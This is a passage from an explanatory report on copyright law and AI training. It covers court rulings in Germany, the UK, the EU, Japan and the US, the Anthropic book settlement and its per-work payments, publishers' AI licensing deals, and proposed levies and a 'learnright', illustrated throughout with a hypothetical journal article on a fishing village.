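A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that the mining exception does not cover a model's memorisation of song lyrics. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the text in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were stored in the model's parameters and that this memorisation was itself a copy. The exception permits copies made for analysis, but in the court's view, keeping the lyrics in the model went beyond analysis and harmed the owners' ability to sell them. The court also held OpenAI, not the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the output.

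The GEMA ruling was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because its parameters did not store the images. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word. If a model counts as a copy only when the work can be recovered from it, the reasoning in the GEMA case would help famous songwriters but do little for an article that appeared once in the training data.

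### Like Company v. Google

The EU's highest court now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complained that Google used its articles both to train its Gemini chatbot and to answer questions. According to the law firm REVERA, a user had asked Gemini to summarize one of the publisher's articles, about a singer's plan to release dolphins into Lake Balaton. The publisher relies on an EU right that protects press publications against online use by other companies.

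Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that he wants the judges to leave the questions about training unanswered. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and he didn't consider training an "online use" of them. He nevertheless advised that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Szpunar (2026) warned in the opinion itself, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional.

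Szpunar was stricter about answers that draw on retrieved articles. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, because the press right protects only the way the article expresses them. But the provider may infringe that right if the system got around a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The provider would be responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent such reuse. The court has not yet decided the case and need not follow his advice.

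Critics disagree about what Szpunar's approach would do for publishers. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found this. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society* had earlier urged the court to be cautious, warning that a rash decision could lead to a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals, without securing creators' consent or a fair distribution of the money.

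The press right won't apply to the fishing article, whatever the court decides, because the directive excludes scientific and academic journals from its definition of press publications. The journal would have to rely on ordinary copyright.

### Japan

Japanese law requires less of developers. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work as far as necessary if their purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. Reading a novel for pleasure counts as enjoyment, but extracting statistical patterns from it does not. The article covers commercial training and gives rightsholders no general way to opt out.

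The exception still doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. In guidance from 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also warned that training can fall outside the exception if the developer intends the model to reproduce the creative expression in its training data, for example by tuning it to imitate one illustrator's works. Training a general model on the fishing article would probably not require permission in Japan, even if the journal had objected in advance.

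### The US ban on removing copyright information

None of these exceptions requires developers to name the author. The closest US copyright law comes to a rule about names is section 1202, which Congress passed in 1998. It bans intentionally removing copyright management information, such as a work's title, author's name or terms of use, without authority. The ban applies only if the person removing the information knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will enable or conceal copyright infringement.

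That second condition is hard to meet when a program strips bylines to clean training text. A developer can say that it wanted to save tokens or improve performance, as Meta's lawyers did. And if training is fair use, there may be no infringement to conceal. Chhabria dismissed the section 1202 claim against Meta for that reason, two days after ruling that the training was fair use.

Authors have kept trying because they can usually sue under the section without having registered their work, and a court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. A publisher that proved that a defendant had removed names from 10,000 articles would therefore be owed at least $25 million, even if it had lost no money.

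Three news sites accused OpenAI of deleting authors' names from their articles, with mixed results. In November 2024, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case brought by Raw Story and AlterNet because they hadn't shown that the missing names caused them any real harm. They could not point to anyone who had received their articles without the names. The same month, in the same court, Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept's removal claim proceed, but he did not rule that OpenAI had broken the law.

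In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers claimed under section 1202 that Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, reproduced their work without the notices their open-source licences require. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim because Copilot's code was not identical to theirs, and the programmers appealed. If courts require identical copies, section 1202 will not help an author whose idea a model has reworded. It probably would not help that author even without this requirement, because repeating an idea does not infringe copyright.

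### The moral right to be named

Many countries give authors a separate right to be named, which lawyers call a moral right. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, says that authors may claim authorship of their work even after selling the copyright. In France, an author can't give this right away and it never expires. The historian could have a claim over a French edition of the fishing article that omitted the byline, even if the publisher owned the copyright.

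British law is less generous. Authors must assert the right to be named before they can enforce it, and it does not cover articles written for a newspaper, magazine or "similar periodical", which may include scholarly journals. American law gives this right only to makers of certain works of visual art, such as paintings and limited-edition prints. American authors have tried trademark law instead. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could sell a repackaged television series without crediting its makers, because the ban on misstating the origin of goods concerns who produced the videotapes, not who had the ideas in them.

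Even where authors have moral rights, those rights fit AI training poorly. They protect a particular work, so they could apply if a chatbot printed several paragraphs of the fishing article without the historian's name, but not if it gave the insurance explanation in its own words. It is unclear whether a developer must name an author whose work it copies only inside its own computers, where no reader sees it. In the Munich case, GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, but the court rejected that part of the claim.

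EU law generally requires people who rely on the exception for quotation to name the source and author, unless that is impossible. The exceptions for text and data mining contain no such condition. A company that copies the whole fishing article for training therefore has no legal duty to name the historian, though a critic who quotes one sentence of it may.

### Creative Commons licences and training

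Publishing the article under CC BY might not have secured credit for the historian. The licence requires attribution only from people who need its permission to use the work. Under version 4.0, its terms do not apply where an exception already permits the use. If training is fair use in the United States, or falls within the mining exception in Europe, a developer can ignore the attribution condition, just as it could ignore an ordinary copyright notice.

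Even if no exception applies, the licence requires credit only when someone shares the material with the public, including in modified form. Downloading the article and training on it in private doesn't count as sharing. Publishing the training dataset would, and so would a chatbot's answer that reproduced a substantial part of the article. Whether releasing a model counts as sharing is disputed. If the Munich court is right that memorised text is a copy, anyone who distributes the model's parameters may be sharing the text it has memorised, and might have to credit that text's authors.

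Even then, CC BY would allow a developer to give credit in any reasonable way that suits the medium, such as a link to a page with the required details. A list of authors published with the model might satisfy the licence, but a user reading the insurance explanation would still not see the historian credited.

Creators can also sue under contract law. In the GitHub case, Tigar let the programmers pursue a claim that the company had breached their open-source licences, though he dismissed their claim about copyright information. The historian could try a similar contract claim, but a court would first have to find that the developer had needed the licence or agreed to its terms.

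### What law and scholarly norms protect

The same use of the fishing article can therefore be lawful and still breach scholarly norms, or the reverse.

| Use of the fishing article | Law | Scholarly norms |
|---|---|---|
| A developer copies it for training without asking | Often allowed, depending on the country, how the developer got it and whether the rightsholder opted out | No permission needed to learn from a work |
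| A scholar publishes its explanation in new words without a citation | No copyright infringement, though research rules may punish plagiarism | A breach, if the scholar knew the source |
| A chatbot prints most of it and names the historian | May infringe copyright | Properly credited |
| A program deletes the byline before training | Unlawful in the US only if tied to infringement | No clear rule until someone publishes the idea without credit |

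Copyright also has an owner who can sell it, and in the US and the EU it generally ends 70 years after the author's death. The historian keeps the claim to a citation even if the journal buys the copyright, and that claim doesn't expire; scholars still cite Newton. But only a copyright owner can ask a court to make an AI company pay, and for most journal articles that is the publisher.

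## Who has been paid for training data, and how much?

AI developers have paid or promised more than $2 billion to the owners of books, articles, pictures and online posts. Most of that comes from one settlement over pirated books, and the rest from licences that publishers and websites have sold. The money goes first to whoever owns the copyright or controls the data, so an author's share often depends on a contract signed before language models existed.

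### Which books the Anthropic settlement covers

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the lawsuit in which Judge Alsup had ruled that training was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

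Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies from two shadow libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*, but the settlement covers only 482,460 works. Some of the excluded copies were presumably duplicates, and the others failed one of the settlement's conditions. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and a U.S. Copyright Office registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication.

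US law generally allows statutory damages only for works registered in time. These damages are usually at least $750 per work and require no proof of loss. The owner of an unregistered book would have to prove an actual loss, which for one pirated copy might be the price of the book.

Several owners of excluded works, including eight Italian publishers, objected. Martínez-Olguín replied that people outside the class cannot object to its settlement but keep their right to sue. That right is worth little in an American court if the book is unregistered. Some authors were not paid for books because their publishers had never registered them. One author quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* missed the payment on three books this way, and the same publisher gets half the money for the two it did register.

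The settlement covers only books, so the fishing article was not eligible. The later scholar's book could have qualified if its publisher had registered it.

### How much each book earns

Published figures for the payment range from $3,000 to $3,400 because people divide different sums by different numbers of books. Dividing $1.5 billion by all 482,460 listed works gives about $3,109. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent, and the unclaimed money goes to those who claimed, which raises the figure to about $3,405 before deductions. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated what would remain after deductions, and Writer Beware reproduced the calculation.

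| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Fees for the authors' lawyers | −$101,561,111 |
| Expenses so far | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for claimants | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed work | $3,127 |

The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) estimated about $3,000 per work before fees, when nobody knew how many owners would claim or how much the lawyers would get. The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín calculated that the lower sum was almost seven times their normal bill, called that a windfall, and allowed 3.75 times the bill instead. Her award left about $195 more for each claimed work than the $187.5 million request would have.

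Many objectors thought the payments were too small because the law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. At that rate, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion. Martínez-Olguín answered that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that an appeals court might have struck down a huge award. The payment of about $3,000 per work is also four times the usual minimum. These are good reasons to settle, but they don't show what each book was worth to Anthropic. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors consider the payment small compared with the continuing threat they see from AI companies.

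Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and the judge allowed two late requests, from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells. Both are now among about 100 authors and publishers who have sued separately. These plaintiffs could win far more than $3,127 per work, but they could also lose their cases.

### How authors and publishers divide it

If more than one person or company holds rights in a book, they share its payment. For most books, they can choose a default even split between author and publisher, which gives each about $1,564. Educational works have no default, so their authors and publishers must follow the contract. An author who has regained the rights or self-published the book can claim the whole sum.

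The default favours publishers with many titles. Bloomsbury announced that the settlement included 14,087 of its titles, which Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware calculated would come to $21 million at $1,500 per title. The real figure will be lower if authors have recovered the rights to some of those titles. Many authors resent sharing the money because they feel that piracy and AI training hurt them more than they hurt publishers. Publishers could reply that they also owned rights in the pirated books, and that publishing contracts commonly split the proceeds of copyright suits equally.

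In September 2026 the Authors Guild reported that several publishers had wrongly claimed 100 percent of the payment and were correcting their claims. Disagreements can also be clerical. The technical writer Shelley Powers complained in Powers (2026), *Anthropic Settlement*, that the administrator still listed seven of her books as disputed, although she and her publisher had confirmed the same split. Claimants who cannot agree can go to a neutral, court-appointed official, whose decision is final.

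Wizards of the Coast is giving writers its share of the Anthropic settlement for about 400 Dungeons & Dragons books, roughly $3,000 per book, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share on about 400* (2026). The company could have kept the money because it hired people to write the books and owns them outright. The writers' contracts gave them no claim to it.

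### Whether the money has gone out

Three appeals followed the approval in August. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the legal fees. The third came from a class member who objected to the fees, the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

The first payments went ahead despite the appeals. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website announced them for the week of 23 November 2026, and the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the amount as $2,203.56 per work, about 70 percent of the total. An author on the default split gets $1,101.78 of that. Milan had confirmed receiving her payment by the end of that week, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). Books still in dispute will have to wait for a later round.

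The approval order sets no timetable for the instalments. In August, the Textbook & Academic Authors Association told members in *Bartz v Anthropic when to expect payments next steps* (2026) that Anthropic would be paying into the fund until September 2027. But the company must complete its payments within 30 days of a stock market listing, and it listed on 19 November. Faisal puts the outstanding sum at $450 million plus interest, due around 19 December.

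### What the settlement paid for

When Anthropic settled for $3,000 a book, the claims still awaiting trial concerned piracy, and Anthropic denies having trained its commercially released models on the pirated collections. Martínez-Olguín judged the payment against statutory damages and the risks of a trial, and did not consider what a training licence would cost. Faisal therefore misreads the settlement in calling $3,000 a book the first court-recognised value for AI training data. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that bought a second-hand copy of each book and scanned it, as Anthropic later did, would owe nothing.

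Besides their piracy claims, the authors gave up the right to sue over any copying of the listed books that Anthropic did before 25 August 2025 to build its models. They can still sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic has done since that date. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it received no licence for future training.

One objector asked for Anthropic's models to name their sources. Martínez-Olguín answered that such requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The settlement is the largest payment in the history of copyright class actions, but it does not require anyone to credit an author.

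### What scholarly publishers have sold

Licences show what developers will pay for permission better than the settlement does, though publishers rarely disclose the full terms. Wiley, which publishes textbooks and journals, reported $23 million in AI licensing revenue for the financial year that ended in April 2024, and $40 million for the following year. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft in May 2024, with a first payment of more than $10 million and further payments until 2027. Informa later told investors to expect more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024.

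Neither Taylor & Francis nor Wiley asked its authors before licensing their work. Ruth Alison Clemens, a literary scholar who had published with Taylor & Francis, complained publicly in 2024 that the company had not told authors about the Microsoft deal or let them decline. Taylor & Francis replied that authors would receive royalties according to their contracts. Wiley gave a similar answer and said that authors could not opt out.

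In 2024, Cambridge University Press asked its authors to opt in to a contract addition that would let it license their books for AI in return for a royalty. In 2025, Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors that it would license their books for AI unless they opted out, and that they would probably earn less than $100 per title from each licence. An opt-out brings in many more books, because authors who never read the letter count as agreeing.

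### One academic's share

Suppose the scholar who cited the historian of the fishing village published the book with a large academic press in 2005. The scholar gave the press an exclusive licence to publish it and to sell subsidiary rights, such as translation rights. Under the contract, which both signed without thinking about AI, the press pays the scholar 10 percent of its receipts from electronic editions and 50 percent of those from subsidiary rights.

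The press now licenses 50,000 books to a developer for $10 million and divides the money equally among them, so each book earns $200. The scholar gets $100 if the press treats the deal as a sale of subsidiary rights, or $20 if it treats the deal as an electronic sale. Either sum would appear as one line on the next royalty statement, and some presses hold back payment until the amount owed reaches a minimum. A press that divided the money in proportion to sales would pay more for popular textbooks and less for this scholar's book.

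If the book qualified for the Anthropic settlement and the parties used the default split, the scholar would get about $1,564, at least 15 times as much as from the licence. University of California Press is filing claims for all the affected titles it knows of. Its *Anthropic Settlement* explains that the administrator pays authors directly, so publishers don't have to pass the money on.

The same press might also own the regional journal and include the fishing article in a second licence. The historian, like most journal authors, signed over the copyright without any right to royalties. The press could sell the article to several developers without having to pay the historian or disclose the sale.

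### Trade books, news and pictures

HarperCollins offered much more per book than the scholarly presses. In November 2024 it asked some authors to let a technology company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, train on selected older non-fiction titles for three years. Authors could refuse. The fee was $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. The Authors Guild welcomed the request for consent but thought half was far too much for a publisher to keep for merely passing on a licence.

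HarperCollins could pay more per title because it selected a limited number of books and needed each author's agreement, whereas scholarly publishers with broad contracts already held the rights. A bundle of specialist monographs may also be worth less per book to a developer, though nobody outside the deals can check this.

News companies have signed some of the largest licences. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. It also reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. These sums cover showing articles in answers as well as training, so they are poor evidence of what training alone is worth.

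Staff reporters usually have no claim to the fees, because their employer owns what they write. France is an exception, because its version of the EU's press right requires publishers to share this kind of income with their journalists. Under an agreement with its journalists, *Le Monde* gives them a quarter of its income from such deals.

Stock image companies started earlier. Bloomberg reported that Shutterstock earned $104 million in 2023 from licensing its library to AI developers. Shutterstock pays photographers and illustrators through a Contributor Fund, set up in 2022, in proportion to how much of their work is in the datasets it sells. It has not published what percentage of revenue goes into the fund. Contributors who posted their early payments online had received less than a cent per image, so someone with 2,000 images would have earned less than $20 at that rate.

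| Work and payment | Paid for the whole work | Author's part |
|---|---|---|
| Book in the Anthropic settlement, default split | $3,127 | $1,564 |
| The same book after the author recovers the rights | $3,127 | $3,127 |
| HarperCollins title, three-year licence | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Johns Hopkins title, one licence | Not published | Probably under $100 |
| Monograph in the invented licence | $200 | $20 to $100 |
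| Shutterstock image, early payments | Not published | Under one cent |
| Journal article after a transfer of copyright | Not published | Usually nothing |

A developer can license the same work repeatedly, while the settlement pays only once. An academic would still need at least 15 licences at the Johns Hopkins rate to match half of one settlement payment.

### Which licences require credit

Some licences provide for credit, mostly in answers that display or retrieve the licensed text. Under Axel Springer's December 2023 agreement, ChatGPT's summaries of the publisher's news articles include attribution and a link. The *Financial Times* announced similar terms in 2024. Wiley and Anthropic formed a partnership in 2025 to set standards for how AI tools use journal articles, including author attribution and citations. If Claude retrieved a historian's article through such a partnership, its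 answer could name the historian.

Training licences require less attribution. Informa told investors that its agreement with Microsoft limited word-for-word extracts and included "alignment on the importance of detailed citation references", which is weaker than a duty to cite. HarperCollins also limited how much of a book a model could reproduce, but did not announce any requirement to name the author. Developers cannot reliably trace an idea from a model's parameters to a book, so publishers could hardly demand much more for now. They could, however, ask for a public list of the licensed titles, which requires no tracing.

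### Do the fees reach creators?

Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, doubts that licensing can be justified as a way of protecting creators. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on her October 2026 paper, *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*. She warns that appeals to human rights can be used to justify AI payments from which creators get "little or nothing".

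Her argument begins with a European Parliament resolution of March 2026, which describes widespread copyright violations by AI companies as violations of creators' fundamental rights. The main international treaty on economic and cultural rights, from 1966, does protect an author's "moral and material interests" in a work. But that human right stays with the person who made the work, even if a publisher or record label buys the copyright. Under the EU's opt-out system, any licence fee goes to the rightsholder, so stronger copyright may increase a publisher's income without increasing the author's.

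This is mainly a legal argument and doesn't measure how much money publishers keep. The deals suggest that the amount varies widely. Izyumenko's warning fits the fishing article exactly and the Taylor & Francis licence fairly well, since its authors had no say and depend on old contracts. It fits the HarperCollins deal less well, because authors had to agree and kept half. Many authors also received at least half under the settlement, although some had to correct their publishers' claims first.

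Publishers can also argue that most authors could not have sold a licence on their own, because a developer wants thousands of books and will not negotiate over a single book. Publishers may also spend some of the income on new books. Neither point shows that authors get a fair share, but both suggest that some authors would get nothing if publishers stopped licensing. Izyumenko also finds weaknesses in the alternatives, including a levy on AI companies.

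### People the payments miss

Authors who never had a royalty contract are the most likely to receive nothing. Journal authors make up a large part of this group, and many of them wrote the careful text on specialised subjects that developers now pay for most readily. Those who published under CC BY have already given everyone permission to copy their articles, so developers have little reason to buy a licence.

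Writers outside the United States are at a further disadvantage. Most countries have no copyright register because the Berne Convention forbids making foreign authors' rights depend on one. A novelist in Kenya or Italy would have had little reason to register with the US Copyright Office before 2025, yet registration there decided who could join the settlement. Foreign authors whose books had American editions had a better chance of qualifying, because American publishers often register their books. Most of the large publicly known licences are also with publishers in English and a few other European languages.

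People who write for free websites have supplied a great deal of text and get almost none of the money paid for it. When Reddit prepared to sell shares in 2024, it disclosed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. Its users wrote the posts and still own the copyright in them, but Reddit's terms of use let the company license the posts to others, and the users received none of the $203 million.

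Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024 and promised that ChatGPT would attribute answers to the Stack Overflow community. Some users tried to delete or deface their own answers in protest, and Stack Overflow restored the text and suspended several users. They had published their answers under a Creative Commons licence that requires naming the individual author, which a credit to the community does not do.

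## What payment schemes have been proposed, and how would they work?

Licences between one publisher and one developer leave out most of the people whose writing trained the models. Several proposals would include more of them. Some would let developers buy permission from many rightsholders at once. Others would let developers train without permission but require them to pay a share of their revenue or compensate authors who lose income.

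### Voluntary collective licences

Rightsholders can authorise an organisation to license all their works together. A developer pays the organisation one fee for a blanket licence to the whole collection, and the organisation divides the money among the rightsholders by its own rules. Rightsholders who dislike the terms can stay out. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, recommend this arrangement where negotiating over a single work would cost more than the licence is worth. To license the fishing article alone, a developer would have to find its owner, agree on a price and sign a contract for about 10,000 tokens of text. With a blanket licence, developers would also not have to guess how courts in different countries will rule on training.

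Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences. Few of the licences the paper describes cover chatbot training. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has launched a licence that lets AI developers use published text for training and retrieval. The Copyright Clearance Center's licence covers AI use inside the businesses that buy it. In Australia, staff at Copyright Agency's business customers have been allowed to put licensed news articles into prompts since May 2025, according to the agency's *Collective licensing for AI*.

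Sag doubts that licensing can ever cover the web, and he questions whether the Copyright Clearance Center has authority from the right people to sell AI licences. He also asks how such an organisation would share out its money. ASCAP, which licenses public performances of music in the United States, has data on which songs get played, and it still doesn't pay songwriters until they have earned at least $1, or $100 if they want a cheque. Nobody can reliably count which works a language model draws on. A similar organisation for language models could therefore only divide its money equally among everyone with a possible claim, including people who wrote social media posts, and most shares would be too small to send. Sag thinks such a scheme would work more like a tax than a licence.

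A collecting society could reply that it has to pay only its own members, and that it can divide a fee according to the number of works copied without knowing how much each one contributed to the model. This is a fair answer for books and journals, but Sag's main point still holds, because a licence limited to members leaves most of the web unlicensed.

Getting creators to join collective licensing schemes is difficult even for books and journals. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) reports, citing a 2025 EU Council questionnaire, that collective licences for AI training remained "rare in the EU". Small creators often don't know that a scheme exists or lack the time to join it. The largest AI companies can negotiate directly with the largest publishers, so a collecting society has little bargaining power over those companies.

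Some countries deal with this through extended collective licensing. Once a society represents a substantial number of rightsholders in a field, the law extends its licence to everyone else in that field. Those who object can usually opt out, but people who never hear about the scheme count as agreeing. If a society of journal publishers obtained such a licence, the licence would cover the regional journal even if the journal had never joined, and the society would have to set money aside for it.

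### Open Future's plan for a European levy

A statutory licence goes further, because the law grants permission and no rightsholder has to agree. A levy pays for such permission through a charge on a product or revenue. Gervais and Finlay cite the charges on blank CDs and phone storage that some countries introduced because no songwriter could monitor what people copied at home. A study published by the European Parliament (2025) favoured a compulsory licence for AI training, with a regulator setting the rate.

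Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested in a draft report that AI companies pay 5 to 7 percent of their global revenue until a permanent system was ready. Open Future, a European think tank that promotes shared access to knowledge, objected in *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* that he hadn't specified whose revenue he meant or what activity it had to come from. It has since answered those questions in its own plan, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026.

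Under the plan, a company would have to pay if it commercially supplied access in the EU to a model whose training included publicly available content, wherever the company was based or the model was trained. A developer that does its copying in the United States can generally argue that European rules on copying don't apply to it, because copyright applies country by country. It would still be subject to European rules on its sales in Europe.

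AI companies would pay a single European fund a percentage of their EU revenue from supplying model access. Research would be exempt, as would developing and releasing an open-source model. A company that later sold access to that open-source model would have to pay.

In return, rightsholders could no longer use their current right under European law to opt out of commercial data mining to block training on publicly available content. An author who wanted to refuse would have to put the work behind a paywall or other access control, and could then license it separately. The plan would not cover retrieval, so a publisher could still bargain over money or credit with a chatbot company that fetches its articles to answer questions.

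Collecting societies would distribute the larger part of the fund to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Authors could not waive their claim, which should make it harder for a publisher to take the money through a standard contract. A fixed share would go to institutions that look after public knowledge, including libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. In Open Future's first version of the idea, *Beyond AI and copyright*, the fund would also have paid for publicly run AI systems.

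Open Future has not settled several matters, including the size of the shares and exactly how to treat open models. It also has to decide how to charge for what it calls "deemed model access", which presumably means a company's use of its own model inside its other products. A search engine that writes answers with its own model may never sell access to the model separately, so the charging rule could determine how much some of the largest companies pay.

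The French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy in the *Financial Times* earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs, on its plan. Companies that would have to pay a levy presumably think they could afford it, but they would also gain from it, because they could train on the public web without tracking opt-outs and their larger American competitors would face the same charge on European sales. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for Britain that would make compulsory payment and auditable transparency conditions of access to the market.

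### What a 3 percent levy would pay

If the EU set the levy at 3 percent and companies earned €10 billion a year from providing access to models there, the fund would collect €300 million a year. If 70 percent of that went to rightsholders, they would have €210 million to share. An equal split among 50 million works would give each work €4.20.

The other €90 million would go to libraries, open projects and similar institutions. If 3,000 of them shared it equally, each would get €30,000 a year, enough to pay part of an archivist's salary. Dividing the same money among 50 million works would add only €1.80 per work.

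An author with one work would need almost 24 years to earn €100, which is roughly the minimum ASCAP will pay by cheque. The payment also depends heavily on what counts as a work. If the fund had to cover 5 billion web pages, each would earn about 4 cents, and the fund would spend more on finding the owners than it paid them.

Dividing the money in proportion to use would give more to popular works. Suppose 1 percent of the works account for 80 percent of all recorded use. Those 500,000 works would share €168 million, or €336 each on average. The remaining 49.5 million, almost certainly including the fishing article, would share €42 million, or about 85 cents each on average.

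The fund would first have to define "use". A developer copies the fishing article and a bestseller into its training data in much the same way, so training records alone would not show which is more popular. Retrieval logs would, but Open Future's plan does not cover retrieval. The fund might have to rely on sales, downloads or library loans, which measure how much people read a work, not how much models use it.

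Open Future's plan includes an author's reserve, a share of the money that would go to authors whatever their contracts said. The table uses an assumed share of half.

| How the fund divides the €210 million | Publisher of the fishing article | Historian |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, all to the copyright owner | €4.20 | Nothing |
| Equally, half reserved for authors | €2.10 | €2.10 |
| By use, all to the copyright owner | €0.85 | Nothing |
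| By use, half reserved for authors | €0.42 | €0.42 |

In this example, the historian, who signed over the copyright long ago, would receive money only through the reserve. For one of the popular works, the author would receive €168 a year from the reserve.

The revenue base matters as much as the rate. If the same companies earned €50 billion worldwide, Voss's lower rate of 5 percent would raise €2.5 billion, more than eight times as much as 3 percent of their European revenue. An equal division among 50 million works would then pay €35 each. But countries outside Europe could well object to a European fund taking a share of revenue earned there, and might introduce levies on the same revenue.

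### Can a law take away the right to refuse?

Rightsholders mainly object that a levy replaces their right to refuse with a small payment. A levy may also violate international treaties. Under the treaties' three-step test, countries may allow copying without permission only in certain special cases. The copying must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work (the ways its owner usually earns money from it) or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

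Kluwer Copyright Blog applies this test to a statutory licence for AI training. A licence covering almost anything a developer can download does not look much like a special case, although exceptions for private copying also affect huge numbers of works and have survived. The requirement on normal exploitation is easier to meet if the licence covers only the copies made for training, because any one work in a vast dataset earns very little, and much harder to meet if it also covers answers that compete with the originals. Adequate payment can prevent unreasonable harm to the owner's legitimate interests, but a scheme that gives owners no way to refuse might fail the test however well it paid.

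A licence limited to training copies would not protect developers when a model repeated a passage it had memorised. According to the blog, a statutory licence narrow enough to pass the test would therefore give developers too little legal certainty, while a broader one would probably fail it.

Open Future's plan avoids some of these difficulties. Authors could still refuse by restricting access to their work, and publishers could still sell licences for retrieval. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben, whom the blog cites, warned that charging for training in advance could hold back development, and Open Future's levy applies to sales instead. The plan's weakest point is that authors would have no other way to refuse. A poet, for example, could not let people read her poems for free online and also keep models from training on them.

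Supporters of a levy can reply that a right to refuse brings in little money when the largest companies would never agree to share their revenue. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright* discusses GPT-NL, a Dutch model that uses only licensed material. By sharing money with the rightsholders who take part, the project has "in effect, reinvented a levy by contract". But a contract can't compel large commercial developers to join, and the payments wouldn't be worthwhile without their revenue.

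### Learnright

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose giving rightsholders more control through a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license machine learning from a work. People could still learn from the work as they always have. The justification is that a rule suited to human readers doesn't suit machines, which can process information far faster and more cheaply than a person.

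Owners would have to register a work to claim a learnright, whereas copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text. RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* explains that the registration would identify the owner and give a developer enough information to negotiate payment. Developers would need permission to train on any registered work and would have to disclose the contents of their datasets.

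*Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'* (Malone and Pasquale, 2026) describes how a market for AI training licences might work. A clearinghouse like ASCAP could sell the licences, or competing brokers could specialise in news, fiction or art. Supply and demand would set the price, and large companies would pay more than start-ups. Auditors would examine developers' records of their data sources, employees who reported unlicensed use would earn rewards, and penalties would have to exceed the licence fees a company had avoided.

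The audits would cover only what went into the training data, so nobody would have to trace an answer back to a work. This part of the proposal therefore avoids one of the difficulties Sag describes. A clearinghouse selling one licence to thousands of works would still have to decide how to divide the fee.

Malone and Pasquale acknowledge that some legal scholars consider collective licensing too cumbersome for AI, and reply that useful payment schemes have emerged for other new technologies. Their stronger answer is the register. They expect most people not to bother registering work of little commercial value, and a developer could train on anything unregistered without asking.

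That division would exclude many of the people who missed out on the Anthropic settlement because their books were not registered. The fishing article's publisher would have little reason to register it. Foreign authors might also object, though it is uncertain whether the Berne Convention's ban on registration requirements would apply to a new right.

According to Sag, Pasquale and Haochen Sun also proposed a levy in 2024, which AI providers would pay to compensate copyright owners, along with a simple way for owners to opt out. Under the newer proposal, owners would opt in instead, but those who do would get a right they can sell.

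### Compensation for proven losses

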